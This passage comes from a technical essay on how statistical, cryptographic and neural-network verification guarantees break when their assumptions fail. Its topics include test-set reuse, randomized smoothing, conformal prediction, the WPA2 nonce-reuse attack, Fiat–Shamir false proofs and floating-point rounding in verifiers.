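The privacy accountant for DP-SGD assumes that batches are independent. Tests of a finished system need a different kind of independence: nobody can have used the test samples to choose the system. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper on what benchmark scores can support, lists this among the conditions for expecting a score to carry over to new cases. Test runs and labelled examples are expensive, so engineers are tempted to use the same ones to choose a system and to certify it.

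### The best of 100 controllers

Suppose a controller completes 300 independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. Its engineers can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that the controller fails in at most about 1% of runs.

Now suppose they build 100 controllers that each fail in 1% of runs, and test each one on 300 runs. A single controller has a 4.9% chance of a perfect record, so the chance that at least one has a perfect record is about 99%. The 1% bound would still be roughly right, but worse controllers can also get perfect records by chance. If all 100 fail in 2% of runs, there is a 21% chance that at least one has a perfect record, and its reported bound would be half its true failure rate. The method was supposed to produce a bound that is too low at most 5% of the time.

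The calculation with (1 − p)³⁰⁰ is correct only if the engineers picked the controller before the runs. If they pick the best of 100 controllers after the runs, they must account for the chance that any of them had a lucky record, which can be up to 100 times the chance for a single controller. Dividing the permitted 5% by 100 gives a weaker but still valid bound of ln(100/0.05)/300, or about 2.5%.

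The engineers could instead test the winner on 300 fresh runs, for a project total of 30,300. If it completes those without a failure, the 1% bound is valid. Reaching the same bound by correcting for 100 candidates would take about 760 runs per controller, or 76,000 in total.

### Guessing a class, then bounding its probability

Randomized smoothing makes an image classifier resistant to small, deliberate changes to its input. In the version that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, the program makes many copies of an image, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and returns the class that the network most often assigns to the copies. If the true probability of that class is at least p, and p is more than one half, no change to the image smaller than

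R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 1.16. A change of size 1 could alter ten pixels by 80 brightness levels out of 255, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

The proof is based on the worst network compatible with p. Changing the image by δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ without changing its shape. The worst network separates the classes with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Even for this network, the probability of the original class is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R.

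Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it in two steps. They use 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the most likely class, then 100,000 fresh copies to compute a lower bound on that class's probability. The bound is higher than the true probability at most 0.1% of the time. If the guess is wrong, the bound is almost always below one half, and the program declines to certify the image.

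Using one set of copies for both steps would void this argument. If two classes are almost equally likely, either could take the lead by chance, and the risk of a false bound would roughly double. Making the guess separately adds only 0.1% to the computation.

### Noise tuned to each image

A single σ for all images is a compromise between accuracy and certified radius. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was correct on 77% of images with σ = 0.25 but could not certify any at a radius of 1. With σ = 1, it certified 22% at that radius but was correct on only 47%. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (*Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, 2020) therefore tuned σ separately for each image to maximize its certified radius.

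Drawing fresh noise after tuning σ for each image does not make the certificate valid. The proof assumes that an image and its neighbours share the same σ, but each neighbour now has its own. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) showed that such certificates are invalid, and a later version of Alfarra and colleagues' paper also explains the problem.

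Súkeník and colleagues give a counterexample in the plane. The network assigns class 1 to points within distance 1 of the origin and class 0 to all others. At the point (50, 0), a larger σ keeps increasing the computed radius, so the tuning raises σ. With σ = 20, the formula certifies class 0 for every point within about 77 of (50, 0), including the origin. But when the program classifies the origin, tuning that starts at σ = 0.25 lowers σ, and the program returns class 1. If σ were 20 everywhere, the origin would also be in class 0 and the certificate would be correct.

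Even small differences in σ matter for images because each image consists of thousands of numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so the total size of the noise is almost always close to σ√3072, which is 27.7 for σ = 0.5 and 24.9 for σ = 0.45. It typically varies by about 0.35. The two sets of noisy copies therefore barely overlap, and a network's outputs on one give almost no information about its outputs on the other. Súkeník and colleagues calculate that, for p = 0.999, no certificate is possible if a neighbour's σ is less than 95.3% of the original. For images of 256 by 256 pixels, the limit is 99.4%.

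Alfarra and colleagues repair this by having the program store every image it has classified, together with its certified region. A new image that falls inside an old region gets the old answer, and the program shrinks any new region that would overlap an old one of a different class. In their experiments, no two regions with different classes overlapped.

Súkeník and colleagues object that the answers now depend on the order in which images arrive, and that two phones with different histories could issue contradictory certificates. They also point out that the radius formula is no longer needed. The 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images are so far apart that a program could give each one a radius of 4 or 5 without overlap. This objection is persuasive, so the absence of overlaps in the experiments is weak evidence for the computed radii.

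Their own repair lets σ change only slowly from one image to the next and computes each radius for the least favourable σ nearby. The resulting certificates are valid, but they improve on a constant σ only at low noise levels, and numerical problems prevent their use on large images.

A newer repair, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), uses two smoothed classifiers. The first chooses σ from a short list and certifies a radius within which that choice stays the same. The second classifies the image with the chosen σ and certifies its own radius. Within the smaller of the two radii, every neighbour has the same σ, so the original argument applies. The certificate can fail if either step fails, so the two failure probabilities are added. The method works on large images and takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal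 Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) still warns about the original mistake in recent methods.

### Calibrating a set of answers

Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with almost any model and needs only a calibration set of examples with known answers.

1. Give every calibration example a score that is high when the model finds the correct answer unlikely.
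2. Sort the n scores and take the one at position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, as the threshold.
3. For a new question, include every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration examples, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The proof assumes that the new example and the calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The score of the new example's correct answer is then equally likely to take any of 100 positions among the calibration scores, and in 90 of them it is within the threshold.

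If engineers also use the calibration examples to tune the scoring rule, the rule will fit those examples better than new ones. The calibration scores will then be too low and the threshold too strict. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction*. With 1,000 calibration images, most methods lost almost no coverage because they tune only a few parameters, but two methods that tune many had large losses. In another test on a larger image collection, the loss fell by about half when the calibration set grew from 6,000 to 10,000 images.

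Other measurements also show that the harm can be small. In *Predicted Class Correction* (2026), a method that reused its calibration data covered 89.94% of cases, compared with 90.12% for the ordinary threshold, and splitting the data removed the difference. *SpeedCP* (2025) openly tunes two settings on its calibration set for efficiency and reports coverage similar to that from splitting the data. An engineer who tunes two numbers on thousands of examples probably loses little coverage, but the exact guarantee is void, and only a separate test can show how much coverage remains. *Decoupled Conformal Optimisation* (2026) keeps the guarantee by tuning on one part of the data and calibrating on another, so it needs no correction for the number of settings it tried.

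Choosing between calibration sets can do more damage than tuning. In tests of four language models, *Replicable Conformal Prediction* (2026) found that two properly run calibrations produced the same set of likely next words in only 24% to 55% of contexts. An engineer who repeats the calibration therefore has different versions to choose from. If someone calibrates 20 times with 99 examples each and keeps the version with the smallest answer sets, its true coverage will average about 84% instead of 90%.

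A system that filters cases in several rounds can lose the guarantee by using ≤ instead of < when it compares scores to a threshold. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) considers a program that reuses the calibration examples that pass each round. If the program keeps examples with scores at or below the threshold, it also keeps the example that set the threshold, and that example is not exchangeable with a new case that passed. For fixed scoring rules, keeping only the examples with scores strictly below the threshold restores the proof.

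### Changing a language model after calibration

Calibration data can also stop matching the system when someone changes the system. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, studied two routine changes. Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Adjusting the temperature changes how strongly the model favours its most likely answers.

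A model might give the two possible answers to a question probabilities of 80% and 20%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes these to about 94% and 6%. If the less likely answer is correct and the score is one minus its probability, the score rises from 0.80 to 0.94. A threshold of 0.85 set at temperature 1 would now exclude the correct answer, although the model and the question are the same.

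Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They fixed the deployed version at 4-bit quantization and a temperature of 0.5, and aimed for 90% coverage. Coverage averaged 90.2% when they calibrated with the same settings, but 63.9% when they calibrated with other settings, with a worst case of 50.8%. The effect varied between models and data sets, and some mismatches produced more coverage than intended, so no fixed safety margin would suit every case.

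One repair they examine is to calibrate separately for every combination of settings that might be in use and apply the largest threshold. This restores the guarantee for each calibrated combination, but makes the answer sets larger and less informative.

Changing the questions can also break the guarantee. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tests a related method, which removes doubtful claims from a language model's answers. When the calibration data came from a different source than the test questions, the guarantee frequently failed on all three data sets. Some scoring methods that seemed robust with one scoring model did worse with another.

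### Designs computed from sampled conditions

Scenario optimization uses the same samples to create a design and to certify it, which its theorem allows. Engineers draw N random conditions, compute the best design that works in all of them, and obtain a bound on the probability that it fails in a new one. For example, they could measure the braking car's stopping distance in 300 random road conditions and set the safe gap to the longest. The chance that more than a fraction ε of new conditions need a longer gap is (1 − ε)³⁰⁰, so with 95% confidence, at most about 1% of new conditions do. The same bound applies to a controller chosen in advance.

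Reusing the samples doesn't weaken the bound here because a single sample determines the gap. More flexible designs can fit the samples more closely, which makes the bound worse. For a convex problem (one in which every local optimum is also global) with ten adjustable numbers, 300 samples give a bound of about 5%. *Scen-Opt* (2026), which describes a software toolbox for such problems, uses a version of the theorem in which the bound depends on the design's complexity, roughly the number of samples needed to determine the design.

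The theorem covers one set of samples and one design computed from it. If the engineers compute a gap from each of 20 sets of 300 road conditions and choose the shortest, the chance that it fails in more than 1% of conditions rises from 5% to about 63%.

Engineers also reuse samples when they check a second requirement, such as passenger comfort, after the design is complete. Even if the design meets it in all 300 conditions, the 1% bound does not follow, because the design depends on those conditions. The usual solution is a separate test set. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (2026) proves that the original samples can be enough if the engineers use an extended measure of complexity that accounts for the new requirement.

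Engineers can also combine the two approaches. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) shows how to compute the design from some of the samples and use the rest to tighten the bound. This helps when solving the problem with all the samples would take too long. The paper warns that the result is for judging a finished design, not for adjusting one until it meets a target.

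### Asking one test set many questions

Correcting for the number of candidates is harder when each result influences what the engineers try next. Suppose they test one design after another on the same 300 cases and learn only whether each passed. After ten tests they have seen one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of answers, so they can have arrived at no more than 1,024 designs. If the final design has no failures, the corrected bound is ln(1,024/0.05)/300, or 3.3%. After 100 tests the bound is 24%, which is nearly useless.

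Dwork and colleagues developed the reusable holdout, a way to check more results against the same test data, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The engineers can study their training data freely but can reach the test data, or holdout, only through a program. In one version, the program reports only whether a result from the training data also holds on the test data, and it stops after a fixed number of mismatches. If it allows three mismatches in 100 tests, there are about 167,000 possible sequences of answers instead of 2¹⁰⁰, and the bound for 300 cases falls from 24% to 5%.

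Another version reports the training score if the test score is close to it, and otherwise reports the test score with random noise added. The proof uses differential privacy. If no single test case can affect the reported scores much, those scores cannot lead the engineers to a design that fits only the test cases.

The drawbacks are that the method gives less information and can handle only a limited number of failed hypotheses. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that this number grows only with the square of the size of the test set. The guarantee also depends on nobody bypassing the program, so an engineer who opens the test file to investigate a failure voids the guarantee for later designs.

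Reusing a test set requires more data when submissions receive detailed feedback. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies leaderboards that score models on several criteria. With many criteria, the test set must grow in proportion to the square root of the number of submissions, so four times as many submissions require twice as much data. The paper demonstrates the weakness with deliberate attacks on four language-model benchmarks, but does not establish how often ordinary development has the same effect.

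AI agents that improve themselves can reuse a benchmark in every round, keeping each change that appears to raise the score. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) found that up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under other evaluation methods were not real improvements. The paper's method, which corrects for repeated testing and reuse, reduced this to 0% in the experiments, and the agents' final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative.

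*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) takes a simpler approach and adds an allowance for reuse, β, to the score that a change must reach. A larger β rejects more false improvements but also more useful ones. The paper does not derive β from a full model of how agents use earlier results, so the user has to choose it. The guarantee holds only if β is large enough, as with the norm bound in SafeOpt.

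## Cryptographic proofs that assume fresh or random values

Many cryptographic proofs assume fresh or random values, much as a statistical certificate assumes fresh samples. A nonce must never be used twice with the same key, and a challenge in a proof system must be random. The Wi-Fi standard let nonces repeat so that devices could cope with lost messages. Designers of proof systems replace random challenges with the output of a fixed function so that the prover and verifier don't need to exchange messages.

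### What a security proof establishes

Nobody knows how to prove that a practical cipher is secure without making assumptions, so cryptographers use reductions. A reduction shows how to turn any successful attacker into a program that solves a problem researchers believe is infeasible, such as distinguishing the output of the AES cipher from random bits. If the problem is infeasible, no such attacker exists. The proof covers only attackers who fit its model, which might let them read and alter every message but not look inside the device.

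The security proof for Wi-Fi encryption depends on each packet having a new nonce. The device combines the nonce with the secret key to produce a keystream, a string of bits that looks random, and flips every bit of the packet where the keystream has a 1. The proof replaces the cipher with a truly random function, which no feasible attacker can distinguish from a good cipher. A random function gives an independent value for each new input, so the packets have unrelated keystreams and, once encrypted, reveal only the length of their contents.

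A stream cipher's security proof no longer applies if a nonce repeats under the same key, because the cipher then produces the same keystream. Suppose a device encrypts the messages 1011 and 0110 by XORing each with the keystream 1100. The ciphertexts are 0111 and 1010, which differ in the first, second and fourth bits, as the messages do. An eavesdropper can therefore learn where the messages differ without knowing the key.

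### How WPA2 repeated its nonces

When a laptop joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, it exchanges four messages with the access point, usually a router, in what is called the four-way handshake. The first two messages carry random values, which both sides combine with a secret they already share, such as one based on the Wi-Fi password, to compute a session key. After the third message the laptop installs the key, meaning it starts encrypting with it, and the fourth message confirms this. Installing the key sets a packet counter to zero. The counter supplies the nonces and rises by one with each packet. It has 48 bits, so at a million packets a second it would take nearly nine years to run out.

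Radio links lose messages, so an access point that receives no confirmation sends the third message again. The standard allowed the laptop to accept the repeated message and install the same key a second time, which set the counter back to zero. The next packets reused nonces from earlier ones. Radio noise could cause this, and an attacker within range could force it.

Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens discovered the flaw in 2017, more than a decade after WPA2 was created. As they explain in *Release the Kraken* (2018), every implementation was open to some variant of the attack because the flaw was in the standard. Attackers could decrypt packets, replay old ones and, with some encryption methods, forge new ones.

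How severely the attack affected a device depended on details that no proof covered. According to Vanhoef's conference slides, *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), Windows and iOS were not vulnerable to the four-way handshake attack, though attackers could still replay broadcast messages to them. A widely used Linux client, also part of Android 6, installed an all-zero key when it received the repeated message, probably because a remark in the standard suggested erasing a key from memory after its first installation. On those devices, the encryption had neither fresh nonces nor a secret key.

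### The condition that neither proof supplied

In 2005, He, Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the WPA2 handshake gives both sides a secret key and confirms their identities. Jonsson had already proved WPA2's main encryption method secure, provided that nonces never repeat.

The flaw did not contradict either result. The handshake still produced a secret key, and attackers could not forge its messages. The encryption theorem guarantees that Wi-Fi traffic is private only if the key is secret and the nonces are fresh, so it does not cover repeated nonces. Vanhoef wrote in his slides, "The combination was not proven secure!" The handshake theorem showed that the key was secret, but no theorem showed that the nonces were fresh, because the handshake proof did not consider how often a device installs a key.

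In *Falling through the KRACKs* (Cryptography Engineering, 2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green writes that people had studied each part closely, but apparently nobody had studied them together. Green partly blames the standards body, the IEEE, which works in private meetings and makes its documents hard for outside researchers to get. The standard also had no formal description of the handshake's possible states, so programmers had to work from scattered pseudocode.

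Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, give three reasons why the 2005 analysis could not have found the flaw, each sufficient on its own. The 2005 analysis did not consider the properties of the encryption, modelled only one of the counters, and treated the handshake as a linear sequence of messages, without the transitions that reset counters. It also assumed that the group-key counter, which protects broadcast messages, only increases, but this is false for devices that follow the standard.

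### A model that includes the reset

Only informal arguments supported the first repairs. The IEEE added an official countermeasure to the standard, but in 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens showed that a device that had switched to a new group key could still reinstall the older one. They concluded that key reinstallation was harder to prevent than expected and that a formal model of the standard would help.

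Cremers and colleagues modeled the standard in Tamarin, a program that searches for a proof or a counterexample. The standard is more than 3,000 pages long, and their model covers seven of its interacting procedures, including repeated messages, key renewal and a power-saving sleep mode.

Tamarin normally treats encryption as perfect, so only someone with the key can read a message. Repeating a nonce then does no harm, so the model could not have shown the flaw. Cremers and colleagues therefore added an exception: an attacker who obtains two different messages encrypted with the same key and nonce learns the key. This gives the attacker more than the real attacks on WPA2 did, where attackers could decrypt packets but did not recover the session key. A proof that holds under this rule is therefore conservative.

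Without repairs, the model reproduced the known attacks. Cremers and colleagues then added two rules that Vanhoef and Piessens had suggested:

- a device must not reset the nonce of a key that is currently installed;
- a device must delete its group key before it enters sleep mode.

With these rules they proved that the keys stay secret as long as the attacker has not obtained the underlying shared secrets, and that the two sides of a handshake agree on the key and on who they are talking to. The proof has about 70 intermediate results and takes about two hours on an eight-core computer. Nearly all of that time is spent on two of these results, which show that neither side reuses a nonce when it encrypts, a condition that earlier proofs had left out.

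The new proof restores a guarantee for the design, within limits that Cremers and colleagues state. They list six modelling assumptions, including that a device sends queued messages in order. They neither proved nor disproved that a client receiving broadcasts is safe from group key reinstallation, which would let an attacker replay old broadcasts. Apart from the rule about nonces, the proof still idealises encryption, so it doesn't reduce the protocol's security to the hardness of breaking AES. It also doesn't cover mistakes in particular products. For example, some Wi-Fi chips kept encrypting and sending data after a client had disconnected, which led to a separate vulnerability called Kr00k.

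### Replacing a random challenge with a hash

In a proof system, one program, the prover, sends data called a proof to another program, the verifier, to show that a long calculation gave a certain result. Checking the proof takes much less work than repeating the calculation. The system is sound if the verifier almost never accepts a false result.

Suppose the calculation gives the two numbers 7 and 6, but the prover claims 0 and 0. The verifier treats each pair as a straight line through its values at x = 0 and x = 1. The true line is 7 − x, and the claimed line is 0 everywhere, so they meet only at x = 7. The verifier picks x at random, and the rest of the protocol checks the claim only at that point. If there are 2¹²⁸ possible values of x, the false claim has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of passing this step. The argument requires x to be independent of the point where the lines meet.

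Exchanging messages is impractical when many people must check the same result, perhaps years later. In 1986 Fiat and Shamir introduced a way to avoid the exchange, originally to build digital signatures. The prover computes each challenge by applying a hash function to everything sent so far. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string that looks random. The prover can then produce the whole proof alone, and anyone can check it by recomputing the hashes. *zkComposer* (2026), a paper on proving that a machine-learning model computed a given output, describes this method as standard in such systems. *VRMaaS* (2026) uses it for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training.

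Pointcheval and Stern proved the main theorem supporting the Fiat–Shamir transform. It shows that the transform is sound if the hash function is a random oracle, an ideal function that everyone can query and whose values are independent random draws. A dishonest prover who gets an unhelpful challenge can change its message and try again, but each attempt is a new draw. In the example, the probability that any of 2⁶⁰ attempts succeeds is at most 1 in 2⁶⁸.

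No real hash function is a random oracle. A random oracle for 256-bit inputs would need a table of 2²⁵⁶ random values, whereas a real hash function is a short program that anyone can read. The theorem therefore does not strictly apply to any system in use. Cryptographers have instead treated it as evidence of security, reasoning that an attack would have to exploit a weakness in the particular hash function.

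Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi showed that this reasoning can fail by constructing schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real function. Barak in 2001 and Goldwasser and Kalai in 2003 found such examples for the Fiat–Shamir transform. But all these schemes were designed to fail, and most cryptographers believed practical protocols were safe.

### A false proof in a standard protocol

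Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, extended the problem to GKR, a widely studied protocol named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. GKR proves that the output of a circuit, a calculation laid out as layers of additions and multiplications, is correct. In the version they studied, the prover also commits to a secret input by sending a short value that fixes the input without revealing it. Commercial systems such as Polyhedra's Expander rely on this combination.

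They proved that for every choice of hash function and commitment scheme, there is a circuit and a false claim about its output that the verifier will accept. The result has two main conditions:

- The prover may choose the circuit after learning which hash function and commitment scheme the system uses.
- The system accepts circuits with enough layers to compute both of these functions, plus a small constant number.

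The assumption that fails is that the challenge is independent of the circuit's output. A circuit cannot contain a random oracle, which has no program to copy, but it can contain a real hash function, so its true output can depend on the challenge. In the example, the two lines can then be made to meet at the point the verifier checks. A better hash function does not prevent this. GKR makes it easier because the prover does not commit to the results of the intermediate layers.

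Circuits that compute their own proof system's hash function are common. Engineers often prove that a computer has correctly checked an earlier proof, which lets them combine many proofs into one, and checking a proof involves computing its hashes.

In a second theorem, Khovratovich and colleagues show how to turn almost any circuit into another that gives the same output for every input, but for which the verifier accepts a false claim of the prover's choice. Testing what a circuit computes therefore cannot establish that its proofs are trustworthy, because that depends on how its designer built it. They also describe fixed circuits that do not depend on the hash function, though these need either very many layers or further assumptions. Very simple circuits with one obvious layout, such as those that multiply a long list of numbers, do not seem to be affected.

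### Whether the result matters in practice

In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (Schneier on Security, 2025), security expert Bruce Schneier calls the result exciting in theory but does not expect it to lead to practical attacks. He describes the new situations as less weird than the old ones but "still highly contrived", and considers extending such attacks to natural situations a completely different matter. He accepts that the result rules out a general security proof for the Fiat-Shamir transform.

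Khovratovich and colleagues call the protocol standard and natural. Much of what Schneier writes is compatible with this, because only the circuit is contrived. How much that matters depends on who supplies the circuit. If a company publishes one simple circuit and everyone uses it, a dishonest prover cannot substitute another, and Schneier's view is persuasive. If a service accepts circuits from strangers, a dishonest customer would submit a contrived one. Designers of most proof systems promise soundness for every circuit the system accepts, and that promise is false for the version of GKR in the paper.

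Khovratovich and colleagues suggest countermeasures to prevent the circuits from computing the hash function. Designers could choose a hash function that needs more layers, accept only circuits with fewer layers, or make the prover commit to some intermediate results. Polyhedra made similar changes to Expander after learning of the attack. Khovratovich and colleagues know of no attack on systems with such protections, but whether those systems are secure is an open question.

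Other researchers want to replace the random-oracle assumption or change the transform. Some have proved versions of the transform sound under ordinary hardness assumptions, but so far mainly for calculations without a secret input, and it is not yet clear whether these versions can be practical. *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) works toward a modified transform that resists attackers who can use the hash function's actual code.

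### Conditions that engineers can check

Engineers can test for the failures found in WPA2 and Infineon's prime generator, but no test or patch can turn a hash function into a random oracle. WPA2 let devices reuse nonces with the same key. A test can record a device's nonces and look for repeats, a programmer can add a line that refuses to reinstall a key, and Tamarin can prove that no nonce is reused with the same key anywhere in a model. Infineon's prime generator produced keys with unusual statistics, which others could test for.

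The Fiat–Shamir transform has one checkable rule, which is that the hash must cover the full statement and every message the prover has sent so far. Otherwise, a prover can change the omitted part after seeing the challenge. Programmers have repeatedly broken this rule, which has led to real attacks. Orrù (2026), in *Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, a draft specification for an internet research group, calls the transform "notoriously easy" to get wrong and sets out exactly what to hash and in what format. Following it should prevent most of these mistakes, but the GKR result holds even when the hash covers everything.

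Orrù's draft still states security in the random oracle model. It also supports hash functions that are efficient to compute inside a circuit, which makes it faster to prove that an earlier proof is valid. Supporting these functions conflicts with one suggested countermeasure, which is to use a hash function that needs more circuit layers.

*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) acknowledges that soundness with a random oracle does not always carry over to real hash functions, but says cryptographers generally consider such proofs strong evidence and sufficient for many practical applications. That position is reasonable for a fixed, simple circuit but weaker for a service that accepts any circuit.

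An alternative is to claim only what holds without a random oracle. In *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core*, Kim (2026) proves an upper bound on the probability that a GKR verifier accepts an invalid change to a certain kind of database. For a circuit with a million outputs and 100 layers that each read about a million values, the bound is about 1 in 2¹¹⁰. According to the abstract, all such figures concern the interactive protocol, in which the verifier draws its challenges at random. An engineer who replaces those draws with a hash function needs a further argument before quoting the figure for the resulting software.

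## Rounded arithmetic in place of real numbers

Proofs about neural networks and privacy noise usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers cannot store most real numbers exactly, so programs round almost every result. The errors are normally too small to notice, but a proof that leaves them out does not apply to the program. Researchers have found cases where rounding exposed private records or led a verifier to accept a false statement.

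### Precision and order

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point format, a base-two version of scientific notation with a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits, and an exponent. Single precision keeps 24 of these digits and double precision keeps 53. Because the number of digits is fixed, the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. In single precision, the gap is about 0.0000001 just above 1, but it is 2 just above 16,777,216 (2²⁴).

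In single precision, calculating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0 instead of 1. The first sum is 16,777,217, which single precision cannot represent, so the computer rounds it to 16,777,216 before subtracting 2²⁴. Double precision has enough digits to give 1, and single precision also gives 1 if the computer subtracts first, as in 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1. Unlike in algebra, the result on a computer can depend on the order of additions, and different software libraries and chips add long sums in different orders.

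### What a neural network verifier proves

A neural network verifier tries to prove that a classifier gives the same label to every input in a small region. The region might contain every picture in which each pixel is within 0.1 of its value in a given photograph, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). There are far too many such pictures to test individually.

The simplest method passes intervals through the network layer by layer. Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, and its first-layer neurons replace negative results with zero.

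1. The first neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂, which lies between 2×0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2×0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1.
2. The second computes x₂ − x₁, which lies between −0.5 and −0.1, so its output is always 0.
3. The last layer computes the lead of "cat" over "dog" as the first output minus the second minus 0.3, which lies between 0.2 and 0.8.

The lead is positive throughout, so every input in the region gets the label "cat".

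Intervals do not capture the dependence between neurons that share inputs, so the bounds can be too wide and the method may fail to prove a true statement. Complete verifiers, such as Reluplex, can in principle settle every case, but they need much more computation.

### Rounding inside the verifier

Many complete verifiers pass the problem to an optimisation solver that uses floating-point numbers. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) tested one such verifier, MIPVerify, in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*. They built small networks that give two labels within one region, designed so that rounding in the solver could hide the second label. They tried 8,500 variants with three solvers, and each time MIPVerify reported that the region had only one label. This was false even if the network itself was computed with exact arithmetic. They also added such a component to an ordinary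 image classifier, which then passed verification as before but behaved differently in use. A very small change to the weights defeated this design, but Zombori and colleagues expect that other designs are possible.

Rounding can also inflate a certified radius, the size of change that provably cannot alter a label. For a linear classifier, which labels an input x by the sign of w·x + b, the exact radius is

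R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

No change within the computed radius should alter the label. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for changes that did. Their success rate was over 50% for random linear classifiers, up to 23% for a linear classifier of handwritten digits, and up to 15% for a neural network whose radius came from a verifier. They measured the size of each change with ordinary software, which also rounds. When they used an upper bound on the true size instead, the rates were lower but still above zero.

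The rounding errors behind these violations ranged from 10⁻¹³, which hardly matters in practice, to 1,000. Subtracting a small fixed margin from every radius does not fix the problem, because the error depends on the data and the model. Jin and colleagues still found violations after subtracting 0.1. Their solution computes an interval for each step, rounds its ends outwards, and reports the lower end of the final interval as the radius. The proof that randomized smoothing gives a radius valid with high probability also assumes exact arithmetic.

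### A correct proof about a different network

A verifier that handles its own rounding correctly can still be wrong about the device if it performs the operations in a different order. Suppose the device computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ in single precision from left to right and gets 0. The verifier rounds the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up. If it uses the same order as the device, it gets the interval from 0 to 2, which contains the device's answer. If it subtracts 2²⁴ from 2²⁴ first, its interval contains only 1, which is correct for real numbers but excludes the device's answer.

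Deployed verification means proving the property for the network as it runs, with its actual numerical precision and whatever order of operations the hardware uses. Zombori and colleagues call this a more appropriate and more ambitious goal than verifying the exact-arithmetic network, which nearly all earlier work studied.

The difference between rounded and real arithmetic affects ordinary networks too. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained two image classifiers in a standard way and ran them with five common routines for the same calculation. They took 64 images that MIPVerify had certified and adjusted the brightness until MIPVerify only just accepted them. In 82 of the 320 combinations of image and routine, they found another image inside the certified region that received a different label.

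The number of false claims varied with the routine. A fast method with larger rounding errors produced 32 out of 64, while a matrix multiplication on a graphics chip produced 8. The verifier's rounding may have contributed to the total, but it cannot explain this difference, because the verifier gave the same verdict for all five routines.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, describes a more deliberate case. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently in certain computing environments, such as those with a different precision or order of addition. Even a verifier with no rounding errors does not protect against such a network, because the network does have the proved property in exact arithmetic.

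### How much it matters without a malicious supplier

Murray's experiments treat ordinary and tampered networks separately. They started with a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that is formally verified and calculates with exact fractions, so it could not introduce rounding errors of its own. It certifies an input if the winning label's score leads every other score by more than L × ε, where ε is the radius and L is a Lipschitz bound on how fast the lead can change.

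Murray first looked for false certificates for three ordinary image classifiers in single precision and found them only at radii between about 4×10⁻⁸ and 2×10⁻⁶, which are far too small to be of interest. A search among the certified test images found none at the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3.

The third experiment altered the weights so that rounding errors became about a million times larger, while the exact-arithmetic certificates stayed the same. After the change, the digit classifier was correct on 98.33% of test images, compared with 98.40% before. At the standard radius, the search refuted 24 of this classifier's 9,549 certificates. For the other two classifiers, it refuted 204 (2.5%) and 370 (7.9%). These are minimum figures because the search can miss cases.

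For an engineer who trained the network and runs it in single precision, the exact-arithmetic guarantee is therefore void, but the property it describes probably still holds for most inputs at ordinary radii. Murray points out that this is only because the rounding errors are tiny, which the certifier never checks. The errors grow at lower precision, and in half precision, which keeps 11 significant bits, the false certificates appeared at radii of up to about 0.009.

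Anyone who relies on a certificate when accepting networks from strangers is in a different position. Zombori and colleagues give the example of an authority that certifies AI systems against a safety standard, where a dishonest supplier could design a network to pass.

### Repairs and their costs

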